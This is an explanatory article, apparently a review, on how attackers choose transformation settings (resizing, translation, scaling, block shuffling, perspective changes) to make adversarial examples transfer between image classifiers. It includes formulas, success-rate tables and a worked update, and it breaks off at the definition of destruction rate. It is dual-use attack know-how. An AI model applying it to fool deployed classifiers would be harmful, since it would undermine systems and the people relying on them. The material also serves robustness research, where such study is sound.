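# Choosing input transformation parameters in adversarial example attacks

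## How transformations enter a transfer attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where the change is a faint pattern added to the pixels. A person still sees a washing machine, for example, but the classifier outputs some other label. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term and found that such examples carry over from one network to another. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, examples built against one small network caused a 20.3% error rate on a second network of a different size, while random noise of greater magnitude caused no errors on that second network. Examples built against the second network caused an error rate of only 6.6% on the first.

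Transferability, the ability of an adversarial example to fool models other than the one it was crafted on, matters to an attacker who cannot inspect the model he wants to fool. He crafts the example on a surrogate model, whose parameters and gradients he can see in full, and sends it to the target model. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) calls these models the substitute and the victim, and reports that substitutes trained with only 800 queries to the victim led to misclassification rates of 96.19% on a commercial system from Amazon and 88.94% on one from Google. Many later attacks send no queries and use a publicly available network as the surrogate. The share of examples that transfer then ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018).

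One common way to raise that share is to resize, rotate or otherwise transform the image each time the attacker computes a gradient on the surrogate. Each transformation has settings, and the attacker must pick them without seeing the target.

### Goals, budget and success rate

Targeted attacks, which aim for a specific wrong answer chosen beforehand, are much harder to transfer between models than untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong answer. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that transferable untargeted examples were easy to produce, but targeted examples made with existing methods at the time almost never made another model output the chosen label.

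The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed to any pixel. An adversarial example $x^{adv}$ of an image $x$ must satisfy $\|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where the norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute difference over all pixels and colour channels. The usual value is 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, or 16/255 in papers that rescale pixels to between 0 and 1. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept ε to 16 or less because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

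Attack success rate is the percentage of adversarial examples that produce the error the attacker wants. For untargeted attacks Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark of more than a hundred methods, define it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x_i^{adv}\in A}\mathbb{1}\big(f_T(x_i^{adv})\neq y_i\big),$$

where $A$ is the set of adversarial examples, $f_T$ the target model, $y_i$ the true label of image $i$, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For a targeted attack the condition becomes $f_T(x_i^{adv})=y_i^*$, with $y_i^*$ the chosen label. The untargeted formula also counts an image that the target would have got wrong without any attack. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, avoided this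 by testing only on images that every network in their study classified correctly.

### From one gradient step to momentum

The attacks in this family change the image $x$ to increase the surrogate's loss $J(f(x),y)$, which grows as the surrogate $f$ assigns less probability to the true label $y$. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $\nabla_x J$, has one entry per pixel, and the sign of each entry shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel would increase the loss.

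Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

$$x^{adv}=x+\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(f(x),y)\big).$$

The function $\mathrm{sign}$ replaces each entry by +1, −1 or 0, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the whole budget $\epsilon$. In a linear model with one weight per pixel, the sizes of the entries can be discarded because the limit applies to each pixel separately. The attacker therefore gains most by moving every pixel as far as allowed in the direction given by the sign of its weight. With $n$ pixels and an average weight magnitude $m$, the output shifts by $\epsilon m n$, which can be large for a big image even though no pixel moves further than $\epsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that neural networks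 behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them, and found that it did.

Kurakin and colleagues split the single step into many small ones and recomputed the gradient after each:

$$x_0^{adv}=x,\qquad x_{t+1}^{adv}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t^{adv}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(f(x_t^{adv}),y)\big)\big\}.$$

Here $x_t^{adv}$ is the example after $t$ updates, and α is the step size. The function $\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}$ keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255. They used a step of 1 and, at a budget of 16, twenty iterations. Later papers mostly fix the number of iterations $T$ and set $\alpha=\epsilon/T$; the benchmark of Wang and colleagues uses ten steps of 1.6 for untargeted attacks. Ten steps of 1.6 can change a pixel by at most 16, so clipping only has to keep values between 0 and 255.

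The iterative method (I-FGSM) fools the surrogate more often than the one-step method does, but its examples transfer less well to other models. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) crafted examples on a surrogate image classifier, Inception v3, and tested them on the related Inception v4. The one-step method fooled the surrogate on 72.3% of images and the target on 28.2%, while the iterative method fooled them on 100% and 22.8%.

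Researchers call this overfitting to the surrogate. Further optimisation keeps raising the surrogate's loss by exploiting peculiarities that other models do not share, so the example becomes no more effective against the target and may even become less effective. The term comes from model training. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) compares the adversarial example to the parameters being trained, the surrogate to the training data, and the target models to the test data. According to Dong and colleagues, the iterative method greedily follows each new gradient into a poor local maximum, where no small change increases the surrogate's loss any further. The one-step method underfits because a linear approximation of the loss is inaccurate over such a long step.

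Their remedy was momentum (the method is MI-FGSM). The attacker keeps a running sum of past gradients, $g_t$, and steps in its direction:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu\, g_t+\frac{\nabla_x J(f(x_t^{adv}),y)}{\|\nabla_x J(f(x_t^{adv}),y)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1}^{adv}=x_t^{adv}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}),$$

starting from $g_0=0$. The decay factor μ sets how much of the past survives each step. At 0 the method reduces to the iterative one; at 1, the common default, old gradients never fade. The norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of all entries. Dong and colleagues divide by it because the size of the gradient varies between iterations, and without the division a few iterations with large gradients could dominate the sum. As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) puts it, the sum accumulates the directions of gradients rather than their raw values.

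Momentum left the success rate on Inception v3 at 100% and raised it on Inception v4 to 48.8%. The three methods rank in the same order on newer architectures, but their success rates are lower. Using ResNet-50 as the surrogate against a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture, Wang and colleagues measured success rates of 11.9% for the one-step method, 7.5% for the iterative method and 14.5% for momentum.

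In a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen label $y^*$ and subtracts the step to reduce that loss, whereas an untargeted attack adds the step.

### Averaging over transformed copies

At each step, Xie and colleagues transformed the image with probability 0.5 before computing the surrogate's gradient. They resized it from 299 pixels a side to a random size between 299 and 330, then randomly padded it with zeros to 330. The table gives their success rates with Inception v3 as surrogate and a budget of 15. The last column is for a version of Inception v3 trained partly on adversarial examples made on other models, a common defence.

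| Attack | Surrogate | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Defended Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | 99.9% | 14.8% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| Iterative, random resizing | 99.9% | 35.5% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
| Momentum | 99.9% | 36.6% | 27.5% | 8.9% |
| Momentum, random resizing | 99.9% | 63.9% | 47.9% | 14.3% |

Resizing and momentum each more than double the success rate on Inception v4, and combining them works better than either alone. The success rate on the surrogate is the same for all four attacks, so an attacker who measured only that could not have distinguished them. Even the best combination fails on most images against the defended network.

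Xie and colleagues computed one gradient per step, on one version of the image. Most later attacks compute several and average them. Liang and Pun (2025), in *Dynamic Parameter Optimization for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks*, give the general form, which in the notation used so far is

$$\bar g_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_{x}\,J\big(f(\mathcal{T}(x_t^{adv};\theta_i)),y\big),\qquad \theta_i\sim\Theta(z),$$

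$$g_{t+1}=\mu\, g_t+\frac{\bar g_t}{\|\bar g_t\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1}^{adv}=x_t^{adv}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

$N$ is the number of copies, $\mathcal{T}$ is the transformation, and $\theta_i$ is the transformation value for copy $i$. The attacker draws each $\theta_i$ at random from a distribution $\Theta$ controlled by the setting $z$. The only change to the momentum method is that the averaged gradient $\bar g_t$ replaces the single gradient.

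The attacker computes the gradient with respect to the untransformed image by backpropagating through the surrogate and then through the rotation or resizing. Each copy therefore yields a suggested change to the original pixels, and the attacker ends up with an ordinary upright image. Because the attack averages the gradients before dividing by the norm, copies with larger gradients have more influence on $\bar g_t$. An attack with $N$ copies and $T$ iterations needs $N\times T$ gradients, while plain momentum needs $T$.

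### Kind, range and value

The attacker makes at least three choices when transforming inputs: the kind of transformation, such as rotation, resizing or added noise; the range $z$, which fixes the distribution of possible values; and the value θ that each copy receives in each pass. Papers often refer to "the transformation" and its "parameters" as if these were a single choice. In Liang and Pun's rotation experiments, θ comes from a uniform distribution between 0 degrees and $z$. If $z$ is 24 degrees, one copy may turn by 11 degrees and the next by 20, and the average turn is 12. Turning every copy by exactly 24 degrees would be a different and stronger attack, but a careless description such as "rotation, 24 degrees" fits both.

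The meaning of $z$ also depends on the kind of transformation. Liang and Pun draw the resizing factor between $z$ and 1, so a smaller $z$ gives a stronger transformation. For noise, they draw a separate value between $-z$ and $z$ for every element of the image, so θ is an array. Some attacks use fixed values instead of random draws. Lin and colleagues average over five copies whose pixel values they divide by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 at every iteration, so this list replaces both the range and the drawn value. In Xie and colleagues' paper, θ instead stands for the network's weights. The number of copies $N$ and the probability of applying a transformation are separate settings.

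### One update by hand

This example uses a three-pixel image with original values 120, 64 and 200. The budget is 16 and there are ten iterations, so the step is 1.6. The decay factor is 1, and all gradients are invented. After the first iteration, the running sum is $g_1=(0.5,\,-0.2,\,0.3)$ and the pixel values are 121.6, 62.4 and 201.6.

For the second iteration the attacker rotates two copies, with $z$ at 24 degrees. The draws come out at 11 and 20 degrees. Working back through each rotation to the original pixels gives

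- 11 degrees: $(6,\,-2,\,2)$
- 20 degrees: $(-8,\,-4,\,2)$

The average is $\bar g_1=(-1,\,-3,\,2)$. Its absolute values add up to 6, so dividing by the norm gives about $(-0.17,\,-0.50,\,0.33)$. Adding the running sum gives $g_2=(0.33,\,-0.70,\,0.63)$, with signs $(+,\,-,\,+)$. The pixels move to 123.2, 60.8 and 203.2, each now 3.2 from its starting value.

At the first pixel, the gradients from the two copies have opposite signs, so averaging mostly cancels them, and what remains is too weak to reverse the direction from the previous iteration. If the attacker had used only the 20-degree copy, the normalised gradient at that pixel would have been −0.57 and the new sum −0.07, so the pixel would have moved down. At the other two pixels, the gradients from both copies have the same sign, and averaging preserves it.

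### Why averaging might help

The standard explanation starts from attacks on several models at once. Dong and colleagues argue that an example that fools several models may lie in a direction that misleads models in general, which would make it more likely to fool another model. The results support this argument. Liu and colleagues got a large proportion of targeted examples to transfer with their target labels only when they attacked several models together. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019), examples crafted on four networks using input transformations fooled eight defended models 82% of the time on average. But several good surrogates may be expensive to train or hard to obtain.

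Lin and colleagues proposed creating the extra models from the one already available, which they called model augmentation. They call a transformation loss-preserving if $J(f(\mathcal{T}(x)),y)\approx J(f(x),y)$ for every image, meaning that the classifier does about as well on the transformed image as on the original. Composing such a transformation with $f$ gives a new classifier, $f'(x)=f(\mathcal{T}(x))$, with similar quality but different gradients. For example, rotating the image by 11 degrees before applying ResNet-50 gives one model, and rotating it by 20 degrees gives another. Averaging gradients over $N$ transformed copies therefore resembles attacking $N$ models, and a perturbation that has to work on all of them depends less on the quirks of any one.

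Lin and colleagues measured the loss of four networks on 1,000 images while multiplying the pixel values by factors from 0.1 to 2.0, and found it stable between 0.1 and 1.3. The smallest factor among their five copies is 1/16, or about 0.06, which is below the range they tested. They also tested only unperturbed images. On adversarial images, the loss is often not preserved. Xie and colleagues started from earlier findings that simple transformations can make adversarial examples harmless. This is arguably why the copies are useful, since a transformation that left the adversarial example just as effective would leave the attack little to correct. The definition therefore describes the augmented models on clean images, but the attack depends on how they differ on perturbed ones.

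The augmented models all share the surrogate's weights, so they are presumably less varied than separately trained networks. If the transformation is very strong, combining it with the surrogate produces a model unlike any that someone would train. Liang and Pun develop this point into an account of nearby plausible models. A more modest explanation involves variance in the gradient. Wang and colleagues note that transforming the image introduces variance and that averaging over many copies reduces it. Both explanations could be true, and a higher success rate on target models is not enough by itself to distinguish them.

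### What can guide the choice of settings

The attacker cannot see the target's gradients, so he needs another basis for choosing the kind, range and values of the transformations. The easiest is convention. Lin and colleagues ran the random resizing attack with the probability of 0.5 that Xie and colleagues had chosen, and both groups used the momentum decay of 1 from Dong and colleagues. Conventions make papers comparable, but a default that worked well for one surrogate and ten iterations may work badly for other surrogates or iteration counts.

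Sometimes the attacker knows what will happen to the image before it reaches the model. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone under ordinary indoor light, without careful control of angle or distance, and fed the photographs to the classifier. Their attack did not model the camera, and they described its success rate as a lower bound on what an attack that did could achieve. An attacker who does model the camera can set the range of each transformation to match the expected conditions. For example, if the camera may tilt by up to ten degrees, the attacker can include rotations of up to ten degrees.

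The attacker can choose among candidate transformations by computing the surrogate's loss under each one. This loss is available at every iteration and requires no other model. Some researchers pick the transformation under which the current example fools the surrogate least, while others do the opposite and favour those under which the classification loss is greatest. Both approaches rely on information from the same model that the example may be overfitting.

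Success on other models is the most direct signal for choosing parameters, but it takes the most computation to measure, because each candidate setting requires generating new adversarial examples and testing them on every validation model. Liang and Pun tuned on eight validation models and then measured final success on eight others.

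## Choosing the kind of transformation and its default range

Published settings tend to stay in use for years. In *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, for example, Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026) ran six older attacks, the earliest from 2018, exactly as the original papers specified.

### Six standard designs

Random resizing and padding, which later papers abbreviate to DIM, has two main settings: the range of sizes and the probability $p$ of transforming the image. Xie and colleagues borrowed the operation from a defence that randomly resized and padded every image before classifying it. Their largest size, 329 pixels, enlarges a 299-pixel image by only 10%, so the classifier receives almost the same picture, slightly bigger and off-centre. They also tried rotation and flipping and found that resizing with padding transferred best, but they published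 no figures for the alternatives. They varied $p$ but not the range of sizes, so there is less evidence for the range than for $p$. The range also assumes a 299-pixel input. Wang and colleagues shrink every image to 224 pixels in their benchmark, where the same relative range would run from 224 to about 247.

Translation (TIM) makes the perturbation work when the image shifts by a few pixels. Computing a gradient for every shift would be expensive, but a convolutional network responds to a slightly shifted image with an approximately shifted gradient. The attacker can therefore compute one gradient, shift that, and take a weighted average of the shifted versions. This amounts to convolving the gradient with a small grid of weights, the kernel $W$:

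$$\bar g_t \approx W * \nabla_x J(f(x_t^{adv}),y).$$

The size of the kernel sets the range of shifts. A 7-by-7 kernel covers shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, 49 in all, with a single gradient computation. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks by an Input Transpose* (Wan, Deng and Wang, 2025) uses this size in its reproduction of the attack. The shortcut becomes less accurate as the shifts grow, because objects start to leave the frame.

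Lin and colleagues' intensity scaling method (SIM) averages over five progressively darker copies of the image. The number of copies also determines the strength of the transformation. A sixth copy would divide pixel values by 32 and be darker than the others, so an attacker who adds copies to get a steadier average also moves further from the original image. The evidence for the default is the test of loss on clean images described earlier.

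Admix mixes a small portion of a picture from another class into the image and keeps the original label. The attacker sets the weight of the added picture, how many pictures to sample, and how many copies to make. If the weight is too high, the surrogate may classify the image by the added object instead of the original one. As Liang and colleagues summarise it, frequency noise (SSA, also written SSIM) splits the image into frequency components, disturbs them with Gaussian noise and a random mask, and converts the result back into pixels. Its settings control the size of the noise and the spread of the mask. Unlike resizing and rotation, which move objects around the frame, frequency noise leaves them in place and changes their texture and contrast.

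Block shuffling with rotation (BSR) cuts the image into blocks, rearranges them and rotates each by a small random angle. Wan and colleagues used two blocks along each side, a maximum angle of 0.2 radians (about 11.5 degrees) and 20 transformed copies of each image. More blocks allow more arrangements but break the object into smaller fragments. Liang and Pun later re-tuned Admix, SSA and BSR on separate validation models.

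Wan and colleagues tested four of these designs side by side. The table gives success rates for examples crafted on Inception v3.

| Design | Gradients per step | Inception v4 | ResNet-101 | Defended Inception v3 | Defended Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 1 | 65.4% | 51.2% | 27.1% | 13.7% |
| TIM | 1 | 38.2% | 28.4% | 29.9% | 22.5% |
| SIM | 5 | 75.3% | 66.8% | 35.8% | 19.8% |
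| BSR | 20 | 94.2% | 85.3% | 48.4% | 27.4% |

DIM and TIM take about the same compute. DIM's success rate is more than 20 points higher than TIM's on the two ordinary networks, but TIM's is higher on both defended ones. An attacker who chose between them by testing on ordinary networks would therefore pick the weaker attack for a defended target. BSR has the highest success rate in every column, but it uses 20 times as many gradients as DIM, so we can't tell from the table how much of its lead comes from shuffling blocks.

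### Keeping the class recognisable

A transformation helps only if it changes the gradient. Twenty copies that differ by a fraction of a pixel take twenty times as much computation as one and add almost nothing. But a transformation that destroys the features identifying the class leaves the surrogate with little to base its classification on, and the resulting gradient may have little to do with how other networks classify the object.

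The attacker can check for this second problem by measuring clean accuracy under the transformation. He takes a set $D$ of unperturbed images that the surrogate classifies correctly, draws a transformation value for each, and counts how many the surrogate still gets right:

$$A(z)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\mathbb{1}\big(f(\mathcal{T}(x_i;\theta_i))=y_i\big),\qquad \theta_i\sim\Theta(z).$$

With no transformation, $A$ is 1. Repeating the count for wider ranges shows where recognition begins to fail, and requires no target model or adversarial examples. For comparison, when Wan and colleagues transposed clean images (equivalent to flipping them left to right and turning them by 90 degrees), seven networks misclassified 43% to 55% of them, but at most 8% of the upright images. A network that misclassifies about half of the clean copies is a poor substitute for one that classifies them well.

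High clean accuracy is not enough, since leaving the image unchanged scores a perfect 1. The attacker also needs some measure of how much the gradients differ, such as the cosine between the gradients of two copies:

$$\cos(g_i,g_j)=\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|_2\,\|g_j\|_2}.$$

A cosine near 1 means that the second copy is nearly redundant. The two invented gradients in the earlier three-pixel example have a cosine of about −0.59, so they point in largely opposing directions. Neither measure has an obvious cut-off. They are most useful for ruling out ranges that do almost nothing or leave the object unrecognisable, and the attacker still has to choose among the ranges in between.

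In *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue that two transformed copies of an image may look quite different and still produce nearly the same response in a network's early layers, which would make their gradients redundant. For each copy, they record the shift in early response relative to the original image, then compute the distance between every pair of shifts. They do this for a convolutional network and a vision transformer, and compare the two sets of distances. Similar sets suggest that the variation between copies is not specific to the surrogate. They add that similar sets are of little use unless the copies also differ from one another in the surrogate, which is the same trade-off measured inside the network.

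### From two to eight degrees of freedom

One way to make copies more varied is to give the transformation more freedom. Liang and colleagues tested this with perspective changes, which alter an image roughly as a change of viewpoint alters a photograph of a flat picture. Such a change moves the point $(u,v)$ to

$$u'=\frac{a_1u+a_2v+a_3}{c_1u+c_2v+1},\qquad v'=\frac{b_1u+b_2v+b_3}{c_1u+c_2v+1}.$$

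The formula has eight free numbers, called degrees of freedom, and the new positions of the four corners determine all of them. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are zero, the denominators equal 1 and parallel lines stay parallel. Otherwise they can converge, as railway tracks do in a photograph.

The attack moves the image's corners at random and computes the rest of the image from their new positions. If all four corners move independently, the transformation has eight degrees of freedom. If three move independently, the attack places the fourth to complete a parallelogram, which leaves six. If only two opposite corners move independently, they define a rectangle, which leaves four. Moving every corner by the same amount only shifts the image, which leaves two.

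Liang and colleagues crafted examples on ResNet-50 with 20 copies per step and reported the average success rate over eight models, including ResNet-50 itself, on which every version succeeded 100% of the time. The last two columns exclude ResNet-50.

| Degrees of freedom | Average as published | Average over the seven targets | Average over the four vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (shift) | 73.6% | 69.9% | 50.3% |
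| 4 (shift and stretch) | 75.2% | 71.7% | 52.4% |
| 6 (parallelogram) | 76.9% | 73.6% | 54.6% |
| 8 (full perspective) | 80.7% | 77.9% | 62.0% |
| Mixture of all four | 82.9% | 80.5% | 66.4% |

Success rises at every step, mostly on the vision transformers, because the three convolutional targets were already above 92% with simple shifts. The largest increase is from six to eight degrees of freedom. To test whether the perspective terms were responsible, the researchers drew four independent corners as before but set $c_1$ and $c_2$ to zero. The published average fell from 80.7% to 77.0%, almost exactly the result for six degrees of freedom.

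The mixture needs some explanation, since eight degrees of freedom already include the simpler changes as special cases. Random draws almost never produce those cases, however. If each corner can land on any of $n$ positions along each axis, the probability that four independent corners form a parallelogram is

$$P=\left(\frac{2n^2+1}{3n^3}\right)^2\approx\frac{4}{9n^2}.$$

At the default setting on a 299-pixel image, $n$ is about 179 and $P$ is about 0.000014. Liang and colleagues therefore choose the number of degrees of freedom first, using eight, six, four and two with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. When they tried equal probabilities, they got 82.0%. Reversing the original probabilities gave 80.3%, slightly worse than using eight every time.

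More degrees of freedom do not always help. Liang and colleagues also tried two kinds of warping that bend straight lines: thin-plate splines, with nine movable points and 18 degrees of freedom, and elastic deformation, which moves pixels almost individually and has many more. Even at their best strengths, thin-plate splines had an average success rate below 75% and elastic deformation below 70%. The parallelogram transformation reached about 76% at its best, when corners could move by up to 0.3 of the image's width. The default perspective attack allows the same movement, so a badly chosen strength does not seem to explain the difference between those two. Liang and colleagues suggest that bending lines damages the structure of objects and makes the gradients unreliable. This is plausible, but they inferred it from attack success rates, and measuring clean accuracy under each kind of warping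 would test it more directly.

They chose the mixture and the maximum corner movement, the best of nine values, by success on the same eight models they used for their main results. This favours their method somewhat, because the older attacks kept their original settings. Results varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points on any one model over five runs. The tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images, are better evidence that the defaults carry over, because the researchers kept every setting unchanged. With Inception v3 as surrogate, the perspective attack averaged 84.8% there, compared with 82.9% for the best older attack.

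An attacker can also combine kinds of transformation without adding copies. Liang and colleagues applied either a perspective change or SID, with equal probability, to each of the 20 copies. SID resizes the image to several scales, pads it and blends in local regions. The combination averaged 85.5%, compared with 82.9% for perspective changes alone and 82.2% for SID. Replacing SID with BSR lowered the average to 83.4%, and combining four kinds gave 85.2%. The benefit therefore seems to depend more on which kinds the attacker combines than on how many.

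### Stretching and shrinking blocks

The block method of Liu, Ye and colleagues cuts an image at random points along its height and width, stretches some of the resulting strips and shrinks others, and joins them so that the image keeps its original size. Neighbouring parts of an object stay next to each other, which is not true after block shuffling.

The method has four settings. By default there are two cuts along each side, at least 35 pixels from the border and at least 40 pixels apart. The fourth setting, $r$, controls how unequal the new strips can be. The attacker draws a score $s_i$ for each strip, uniformly at random between two limits set by $r$, and gives that strip a share of the total length $L$ in proportion to its score:

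$$\frac{2-r}{4}\le s_i\le\frac{2+r}{4},\qquad l'_i\approx L\,\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

At the default of $r=1$, the scores lie between 0.25 and 0.75. Suppose a side of 300 pixels has cuts at 90 and 210, which gives strips of 90, 120 and 90 pixels. If the scores are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6, the new lengths are 60, 120 and 120. The first strip shrinks by a third, the middle one keeps its size, and the last grows by a third.

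The new strip lengths do not depend on the old ones. With $r=0$, every strip would receive a third of the side, so a 40-pixel strip in this example would still grow to 100 pixels. Setting $r$ to zero therefore does not remove the distortion, because its strength also depends on the positions of the cuts. Lowering $r$ to get a milder attack may have less effect than expected.

Liu and colleagues chose these values by average success, using ResNet-18 as the surrogate and 30 copies. The targets were the same convolutional networks and vision transformers as in their main comparison. They then added a perspective change, which they call projection. On its own, projection worked well with a maximum tilt of 30 degrees, but when it followed stretching and shrinking, they settled on 15 because larger tilts could distort the image too much. A default for one transformation may therefore be too strong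 when another precedes it.

The combined method's lead also depends on the surrogate. In the main comparison, every attack used 21 copies. The averages below are calculated from the published results for the ten targets other than the surrogate. With ResNet-18, the network used for tuning, as the surrogate, the combined method averages 88.7% and the strongest rival averages 84.8%. With the same settings but a vision transformer as the surrogate, which is quite different from ResNet-18, the combined method averages 85.9% and SID averages 86.7%. Different settings might restore the lead, or the method may suit convolutional surrogates better.

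### Rotating the finished example

The attacks described so far transform temporary copies and produce an upright image. Wan and colleagues instead crafted examples with existing attacks and transposed the finished image before giving it to the target model. The transposed image is no longer within the perturbation budget of the original, and it visibly lies on its side.

Success rose by 83% on average in relative terms and by 803% in the most extreme case, where an attack from Inception v3 on the defended Inception-ResNet v2 went from 6.2% to 56.0%. But the same network misclassified 46.2% of clean images when they were transposed and only 2.2% when they were upright. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the transposition itself. Compared with clean images in the same orientation, the perturbation adds about 10 percentage points when images are transposed, up from 4 when they are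 upright.

The researchers then rotated the finished examples by 1 degree, which a viewer would hardly notice. On the ImageNet-style images, this raised the attack success rate in 84% of the comparisons, by 6.5 percentage points on average and by as much as 26.5. Examples crafted on four networks at once gained 11.2 points on average. The rotation did not improve success on CIFAR-10.

Rotating the adversarial examples helps mainly against defended models. For DIM examples from Inception v3, a 1-degree turn to the left raised success from 65.4% to 69.8% on Inception v4 and from 27.1% to 37.9% on the defended Inception v3. SIM examples became slightly less successful on Inception v4. Turning clean images by 1 degree probably causes few errors, but the study reports no test of this, so it is uncertain how much of the gain is due to the perturbation. Rotation also recalculates every pixel by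 interpolation, and the resulting blur might matter as much as the angle.

To explain the effect, Wan and colleagues took examples that fooled a model only after the rotation and compared the model's internal responses before and after rotating them. They found visible differences along contours in the first convolutional layer. Some visible difference was to be expected, because they selected successful examples and the 16 channels that changed most. The comparison shows that a small rotation changes responses in the early layers, but not that this change causes the misclassification.

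They also searched for the best angle by rotating examples through a full circle in 10-degree steps and measuring success on the black-box models. Angles between 210 and 240 degrees usually worked best. The search assumed unlimited queries to those models, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who has only the surrogate. Images rotated this far are also nearly upside down, and the models would presumably misclassify many of them even without a perturbation.

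### Number of copies and probability of transforming

If the $N$ copies are independent, the random error in the average gradient falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so moving from 20 copies to 80 halves the error and quadruples the computation. Extra copies cannot correct a badly chosen range, because they only bring the estimate closer to the average gradient for that range.

Liu, Ye and colleagues tested several attacks with 10, 17, 21, 26, 37 and 101 copies, using ResNet-18 as the surrogate. Success generally rose with the number of copies, but some attacks gained much less than others, probably because their extra copies were redundant. Their main results compare attacks at a single value of $N$. This separates the effect of the design from that of the amount of computation, but it can still favour a design that works well with few copies.

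Liang and colleagues timed several attacks on one graphics card, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ten attack iterations. L2T and OPS, which choose or sample combinations of transformations during the attack, use far more copies than the others. The averages again include the surrogate.

| Attack | Copies per step | Seconds per image | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSR | 20 | 0.729 | 77.1% |
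| Perspective | 20 | 0.739 | 82.9% |
| SID | 20 | 1.217 | 82.2% |
| OPS | 200 | 6.311 | 93.2% |
| L2T | up to 225 | 8.127 | 90.9% |

OPS takes about 8.5 times as long as the perspective attack and reduces the average failure rate from 17.1% to 6.8%. Testing robustness on a thousand images takes about 105 minutes with OPS and 12 minutes with the perspective attack, and the extra time is usually acceptable. The kind of transformation also affects the running time. With the same number of copies, SID takes 65% longer than the perspective attack and has almost the same success rate.

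The probability $p$ determines how much weight the original image keeps. On average, the gradient is

$$p\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\nabla_x J(f(\mathcal{T}(x_t^{adv};\theta)),y)\big]+(1-p)\,\nabla_x J(f(x_t^{adv}),y).$$

Xie and colleagues set $p$ to 0.5 to give the original and transformed images equal weight. They then varied it from 0 to 1 while attacking six networks at once, with a seventh held out for testing. As $p$ increased, the success rate rose on the held-out network and fell on the other six. Even a small $p$ raised success considerably on the held-out network while lowering it only slightly on the others. They recommend a $p$ of 1 against a completely unfamiliar model, and a moderate value when the targets may include networks the attacker already has.

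They used these curves to pick 0.4 for a test on defences from a 2017 competition, and crafted the examples on eight networks. Adding random resizing to momentum raised the success rate against the three leading defences from 14.9% to 20.0%, from 45.7% to 69.8% and from 46.6% to 64.4%. It lowered the success rate by about 1 to 4 percentage points on three baseline networks that were among the eight used for crafting. The largest gain was against a defence that itself resizes and pads its inputs at random, which the default transformation happened to match.

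### Defaults and their origins

| Method | Parameter | Default | Setting in which it was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | Image size | 299 to 329 pixels, padded to 330 | Fixed in advance for 299-pixel inputs |
| DIM | Probability $p$ | 0.5 | Equal weight for original and transformed images; later 0.4, from success on held-out networks |
| TIM | Kernel size | 7 by 7 | Value used by Wan and colleagues in their reproduction |
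| SIM | Copies and divisors | 5 copies; 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 | Supported by the loss of four networks on clean images, tested down to a factor of 0.1 |
| BSR | Blocks, maximum angle, copies | 2 by 2; 0.2 radians; 20 | Values used by Wan and colleagues in their reproduction |
| Perspective | Probabilities of 8, 6, 4 and 2 degrees of freedom | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 | ResNet-50 surrogate; success on the eight models of the main results |
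| Perspective | Maximum corner movement | 0.3 of the image's width and height | Same as above |
| Stretch and shrink | Cuts, border, gap, $r$ | 2; 35 pixels; 40 pixels; 1 | ResNet-18 surrogate, 30 copies; success on the target models |
| Projection after stretch and shrink | Maximum tilt | 15 degrees | ResNet-18 surrogate, 30 copies; success of the combined method |
| Rotation of the finished example | Angle | 1 degree | Picked as a minimal change; the wider search over angles used queries to the targets |

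## Matching the range to transformations the example must survive

An adversarial example sometimes has to survive transformations of the input. An object may be photographed from different positions, and some classifiers randomly rotate or resize every input as a defence. Most studies of this problem give the attacker full access to the target model, so the transformation is the main unknown.

### Destruction rate

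To measure how often a transformation undoes an attack, Kurakin and colleagues defined the destruction rate:

$$d=\frac{\sum_i C(x_i)\,\big(1-C(x_i^{adv})\big)\,C\big(\mathcal{T}(x_i^{adv})\big)}{\sum_i C(x_i)\,\big(1-C(x_i^{adv})\big)}.$$

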